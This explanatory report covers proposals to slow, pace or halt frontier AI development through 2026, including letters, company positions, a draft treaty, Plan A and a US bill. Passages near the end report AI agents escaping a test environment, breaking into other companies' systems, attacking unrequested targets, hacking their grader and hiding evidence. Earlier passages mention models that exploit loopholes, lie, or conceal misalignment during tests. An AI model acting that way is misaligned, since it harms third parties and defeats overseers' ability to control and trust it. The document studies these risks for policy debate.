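# Slowing or pausing frontier AI development: the arguments, the mechanisms and the effect of open-weight models

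## What slowing frontier AI means and how the proposals arose

Proposals to slow frontier AI would limit how fast companies and governments develop more capable general-purpose AI systems. They drew wide attention in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, and again in 2026, when leading AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work of building new ones. Supporters want to give safety research, law and public institutions time to catch up. Opponents argue that a slowdown would delay large benefits and let less careful developers or rival states take the lead, and some doubt that anyone could enforce it.

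### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but by the summer of 2026 the frontier consisted of models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived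 assets, which in AI are mainly chips, data centers and power supply.

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private, offers the model through a paid service, and can restrict or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a strong recent example. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which lets a follower gain some of the leader's abilities cheaply. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but has stated that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison reported.

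Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People use the term for different degrees of automation. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and by that standard it had not happened yet. Three months later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, referring to the partial automation already under way.

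### Five measures that news reports confuse

| Measure | What stops | What goes on | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Work on a defined kind of system | Everything outside the definition | When lawmakers lift it, perhaps on stated conditions |
| Pause, or halt | Development of more capable frontier models | Use and study of existing models | On a fixed date, or when a condition holds |
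| Slowdown, or pacing | Nothing outright | Development, at a deliberately reduced rate | When the parties drop the limits |
| Delay in release | Outside access to a finished model | Development, including the developer's own use of the model | When the developer or a government clears the model |
| Building the ability to slow down | Nothing | Development at full speed | No end date applies |

Headlines often swap one of these for another. Anthropic's June essay said that the world should have the option to pause. The headline on the report by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging "a global pause on development", though the article gave the conditions. Fortune (2023) had earlier called the proposed six-month pause a "6 month ban". Coverage also confuses slowing with stopping, which is presumably why Sam Altman,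 OpenAI's chief executive, has explained the difference. In a post quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Altman wrote that progress will stay rapid under pacing, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Delaying a model's release can look like a slowdown from outside but have little effect on development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own researchers already had it, and in a poll of 130 of them that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though Anthropic considers that figure somewhat too high. Governments can also impose such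 delays. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### The inputs a slowdown could act on

Progress at the frontier depends on chips, algorithms, researchers and money. If developers had fewer chips, or could use only a limited share of them for research, they could train fewer and smaller models and run fewer experiments. Restrictions on algorithmic research, or on sharing its results, would slow the discovery of methods that get more capability from the same compute. Fewer researchers, whether human or automated, would test fewer ideas and take longer to learn from each result. Less money would mean fewer chips and smaller staffs, since frontier developers pay for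 both long before a new model earns anything.

These inputs can partly replace one another, so developers could partly get around a limit on any one of them. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a cap on the size of training runs would not prevent much of that growth. Compute still matters because researchers need it to find better algorithms. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and having an independent auditor check the figures. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. Such a cap would require someone to decide which work counts as capabilities research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield,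 2026) argues that it is better to include harmless work than to miss work that speeds progress, since companies would have a motive to relabel what they do.

Automation also makes it harder to separate chips from researchers as inputs to AI development. Anthropic expects that if AI systems did all the research, the pace would depend only on the supply of compute or on how quickly those systems found efficiencies.

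Open-weight models are part of the debate because of a disputed claim that strong free models reduce what investors can expect to earn from closed ones, and so shrink the budget for the next frontier model.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced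 projects might agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and the signers said that point was now.

The proposal was narrower than much of the reaction to it suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not imply a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

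More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading lab paused. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to back it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. He founded another AI company, xAI, that same year. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a second statement, which company leaders did sign. It acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI but asked for no restrictions. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

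### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be done "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and no such system existed yet. The statement gave no compute threshold or date, whereas the 2023 letter had named a model and a number of months.

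Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported that the signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, and the total later passed 134,000. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result because a person can decline to endorse unregulated development without having a view about a race.

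The signers disagreed about what the statement called for. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The wording fits the second reading better, though a developer who could meet both conditions would be free to proceed. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the text did not explain how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often on AI risk, was among those who replied that statements of consensus prompt people to work out such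 details.

### The proposals of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its safety policy, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said at the time that if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors continued, it "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Nolan recalled.

The June 4 essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, extended that reasoning to the whole industry. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, although humans still chose most of the goals. Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. They said that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped, and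 that the agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause by only one lab, they argued, would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

Some readers doubted Anthropic's motive. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the essay appeared. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the essay was not "a genuine call to slow down" and put the chance of a slowdown at zero.

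OpenAI published its position a day before Anthropic's, with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), although news reports presented it as a reply. In the passage reproduced by MLex (2026), the company said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must determine the rules. On June 8, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wanted an international organization that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also set out a plan to build an automated AI researcher and said that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

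Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Both wanted it to be possible to slow frontier AI development, and both were automating the research that might make a slowdown necessary. They differed on who should control it. Anthropic described an agreement among developers who could check on one another, while OpenAI described a decision for governments.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Amodei's September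 essay asked for an actual slowdown. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation in November and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The White House took a different approach. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

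By the end of the year the companies were discussing how to measure a slower pace. In November, Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and listing three drawbacks of the text-prediction measure.

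### The positions and the questions between them

Supporters of a halt want an international agreement that stops development until specified conditions hold. Supporters of pacing, among them Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, want development to continue more slowly. Others reject any coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says each lab already has the incentive to move at a safe pace, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia says market forces are enough, according to Huamani. A fourth group relies on deterrence, with states threatening to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A fifth group would change the rewards and penalties developers face so that caution benefits them. The claim that open-weight models slow the frontier by making it less profitable bears on all five positions, and people who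 want a slowdown disagree about it.

Much of the disagreement is about values, but it also involves three questions of fact. The first is whether extra time would make AI safer, since a delay that nobody uses well only postpones the danger. The second is whether outsiders could verify restraint, and for how long, because a developer or state that cheated in secret could take the lead from those that complied. The third is whether investors cut their spending on frontier AI after strong open-weight models appeared, as the claim about profits predicts, or kept increasing it.

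## The case for halting development by international agreement

People who want a halt believe that nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods, and that only an agreement among states could stop companies and governments from trying. The most detailed version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument along with a draft treaty.

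### The argument

The argument starts with how developers train AI. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody understands them well enough to explain why the model made a particular choice, or to edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not yet solved problems far easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still trick frontier models into ignoring their safeguards, and the models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, before they build superintelligence.

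Proponents of a halt don't claim to have proved that AI would cause human extinction. They hold that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since governments already regulate nuclear plants strictly over risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at all tasks.

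The next premise is that a failure could not be reversed. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but a system able to take power from humanity permanently would leave nobody able to try again, and the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, added in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a misaligned system that understood its situation might conceal the problem until it no longer had to, so good behavior in tests would prove little.

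The third premise is competition. Many company leaders say the technology could be catastrophic but build it anyway, because they expect others to build it if they don't. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

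They conclude from these premises that all states must stop together, and early, because nobody can predict when in training a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to police the use of models as well as their training, which is much more intrusive. The team accepts that a halt would forgo benefits, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that a government could abuse. They think racing is worse on this last point too, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

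### The draft agreement, clause by clause

The United States and China sign the agreement first and form an Executive Council, which can later admit other powerful states. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The head of that body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Any other state may join the agreement, and those that don't lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

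Article I of the draft agreement commits the parties not to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test a system for that, so the draft treats any unauthorized development above its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times the limit. The team would prefer to limit what a model can do, but limits compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

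The draft lets existing models, including open-weight ones, stay in use. It caps their further training at 10²³ FLOP so that developers can't get around the ban by building on them.

Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The chip limit complements the training limits, because a cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years of continuous running to reach the forbidden 10²⁴.

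Article VIII restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but defend it because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year. If that continued, the threshold at which inspectors must monitor a cluster would also have to fall threefold a year to give the same protection. It would drop from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which the team doubts is practical and considers wrong. The team therefore prefers to stop the research and keep the threshold where it is.

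Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years' progress. The team thinks the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would also be evidence of a violation.

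**Stages and enforcement.** The team doesn't expect governments to agree to all of this at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to monitor and disable.

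Many of these provisions have precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required its parties to scrap dozens of them, and nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. The draft's age is a larger problem. It was intended to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, and to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. By September 2026, as the previous section described, Amodei thought this automation was starting. A treaty signed now would probably also need limits on running existing models, which the draft was written to avoid.

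### A pause button in the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies less on inspectors than on making a forbidden training run physically difficult. It has three parts, all of which the paper argues are necessary. Technical controls would be built into the chips, for instance a cap on the operations a cluster can perform or a license the chips need to keep running. A tracking system would follow chips and their key components from the factory to the user. Regulation would set production quotas, export controls and licensing rules.

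Like the draft treaty, the proposal uses compute as a stand-in for danger, and better algorithms cause the same difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a new model matched the best earlier results with less compute. This avoids a ban on research, but the threshold would have to follow the threefold yearly decline in the compute needed, and the panel would sooner or later be regulating ordinary computers. The team also says that several of the hardware mechanisms need more research and investment before anyone could deploy them.

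### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different kind of proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the scenario year by year.

In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both sides declare their chips and stop all new training, while people keep using existing models. Most other countries join within the year. In 2030 research restarts under four principles: developers slow down whenever safety requires it, publish nearly all their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the parties pause again. In 2040, when alignment is much better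 understood, they cautiously resume developing AI toward superintelligence.

Plan A contains two pauses with a slowdown between them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and under the plan the economy would roughly double every year even during the slowdown.

A long agreement lets chips accumulate, so its collapse could start a faster race than the one it had stopped. To prevent that, the proposed terms would have China build its new data centers in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, each country could expect to lose that hardware.

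Plan A and the draft treaty differ most over how to use the time. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate research. They doubt that early systems of that kind could solve alignment quickly, or that people could trust them to try. Plan A calls for building them, keeping them in secure data centers and using them for alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish the work in a decade, but thinks that a huge number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers plausibly could in a few years. His argument depends heavily on the AI researchers being trustworthy, but the plan must first get useful alignment research out of systems whose alignment is uncertain.

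They also disagree about secrecy. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic objected that requiring labs to publish would spread the discoveries that could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Defenders answered that the plan steers progress toward larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because a government can shut down a data center but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. Kokotajlo added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible.

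Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect governments to follow Plan A. They put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% from the project's comparison of plans. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. His coauthor Eli Lifland's estimate implies a 28% risk that misaligned AI takes over under the plan, compared with 75% in an unrestrained race, though Lifland has little confidence in the precise figures. The comparison, as Hamamoto summarizes it, gives no such estimate for Plan S, an indefinite halt. Kokotajlo wrote in the online discussion that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

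### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

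According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

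Del Schlangen objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) that this wording covers systems already in use. The sponsors' press release had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. If the press release is right, the bill would outlaw current frontier models, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

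The objection correctly reads the words that Schlangen quotes. The sponsors could reply that they want to catch dangerous systems before superintelligence arrives, and that systems which speed up AI research are the obvious place to start. But that would justify only a ban on building stronger systems, not a ban on possessing current ones, which even the draft treaty would leave in use. The draft also avoids the problem by counting FLOP, though a FLOP count is only loosely related to danger.

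A second criticism is that the ban would be unilateral. The scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) for that reason and because the ban would be permanent. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said that the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. Until those existed, the American ban would gain only about six months, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about acting at home first. He argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, so slower American development would slow them too, and the United States could then invite China to match its rules.

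Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes in the next Congress. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, according to Reason, so the narrower bill would need its own definition.

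### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that signs of this could include an alignment research field with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

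Someone would have to decide when such conditions hold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved and so end the whole treaty. They mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early.

Finke grades seven kinds of exit condition on four criteria: accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell that it holds), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each state) and precedent (how well similar terms have worked before). Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty.

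| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: the halt ends only if all parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents during the halt | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
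| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body will write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only condition for lifting the halt that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the team opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that took the first result as proof of safety would have lifted a treaty's limits too soon. Companies would also aim to pass whatever test the treaty named, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident.

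Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. The halt would last five years, during which a new organization would propose terms for relaxing it. Those terms would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, and the parties would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The scheme's weakness is that it postpones the hardest choice by relying on conditions that nobody has written yet. Finke therefore can't grade them on accuracy, the criterion he ranks highest.

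The proposals differ widely in what happens if no condition is ever met. Under Finke's terms, parties that can't agree after five years may extend the halt by two more or end it, so a government that wanted to resume development could apparently refuse the extension. The draft treaty's Executive Council can change the limits only by consensus, so they stay in place if either the United States or China objects to lifting them. Plan A also allows its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause ends once the new regulator has its rules in place, whether or not anyone has solved alignment, but the ban on superintelligence has no end date.

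### Could states keep to it?

The weakest premise, which is usually left unstated, is that states which need to stop together could also stay stopped for as long as alignment takes, possibly decades. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) why he and his co-authors doubt this. The American and Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A state that hid a small share of its chips might reach superintelligence in secret after a little more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

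The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer, since 1970, and has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They also regard even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so by their standard a halt that worked only as well as the most successful arms treaty would fail.

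Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that a government would have little reason to cheat if it believed that winning the race was as dangerous as losing it. Nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them, but Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers. This argument works only if both governments are convinced of the danger, and Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. The governments would also have to be strongly convinced. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A pointed out that signing a deal takes less belief in the danger than refusing to run a superintelligence that a rival could be running in secret.

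A stricter treaty would depend less on the parties' motives. If they dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, and the others would have time to intervene. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips, partly to preserve the use of existing AI and partly because governments would be less likely to agree to destroy them. Keeping the chips also makes the treaty easier to break. They also think that a halt of only five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. The argument is therefore stronger for a joint halt of several years, renewed while both governments remain convinced of the danger, than for one that has to last for decades.

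## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Advocates of pacing agree with advocates of a halt that AI could cause a catastrophe and that competition pushes companies to move faster than is safe, but they don't think development has to stop. In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be built safely.

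That last reason matters most, because Scher and colleagues deny it. If methods like today's cannot control a superintelligence, slowing down only postpones the disaster. But if developers are fairly close to adequate methods, an extra year or two might be enough to finish them, and a long halt would give up a great deal for little additional safety.

### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on July 28, 2026, and signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that society may therefore need more time, but that every company and country is under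 pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. They asked the US government to support international work on developing these technical and political tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" if it had to.

The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this and the choice of "pace" over "pause" allowed people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. The signers' comments support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping at all. Dean Ball signed too. He had criticized the 2025 superintelligence statement for not explaining how a moratorium would work, and had since joined OpenAI. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to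 have no plan for one.

Much of the industry's scientific leadership signed, including OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Amodei, Kaplan and several other Anthropic cofounders; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Fortune (2026) also listed Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, Musk's xAI. According to Willison, the number of signers reached 1,324 within a week.

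Support among ordinary employees was lower and varied by company. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's first-day signatures by its LinkedIn headcount. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and many employees may not have seen the letter by then, so the figures are weak evidence of how many disagreed with it.

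Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI might someday speed up frontier development so much that the world would have to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government. The next day, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees signed the letter, but because at least one employer helped shape it, it is better evidence of what the companies would accept than of a staff revolt.

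Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but said it understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by mentioning the better commutes it might offer. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signers wanted time for, would restrain a self-improving machine. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the criticism but thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, since plainer wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

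### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei still held that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts that view with his essay of September 12, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models and named two developments that had convinced him.

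One was the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Anthropic had reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Progress doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to code, since researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. But the figure is consistent with his claim that AI was removing one of the limits on how fast a company can work.

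The other was the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Amodei's account cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and Puel adds that they hid evidence of what they had done. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

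Amodei worries about the same behavior in a stronger model. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for that forecast, and it's the most speculative part of his case. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact date, because a leading developer had trained agents that cooperated in attacks nobody wanted, and its controls had failed to contain them.

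The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began, as Basu noted. But Amodei says milder incidents had happened across the industry, and Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's own models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, as well as one disclosure by Meta.

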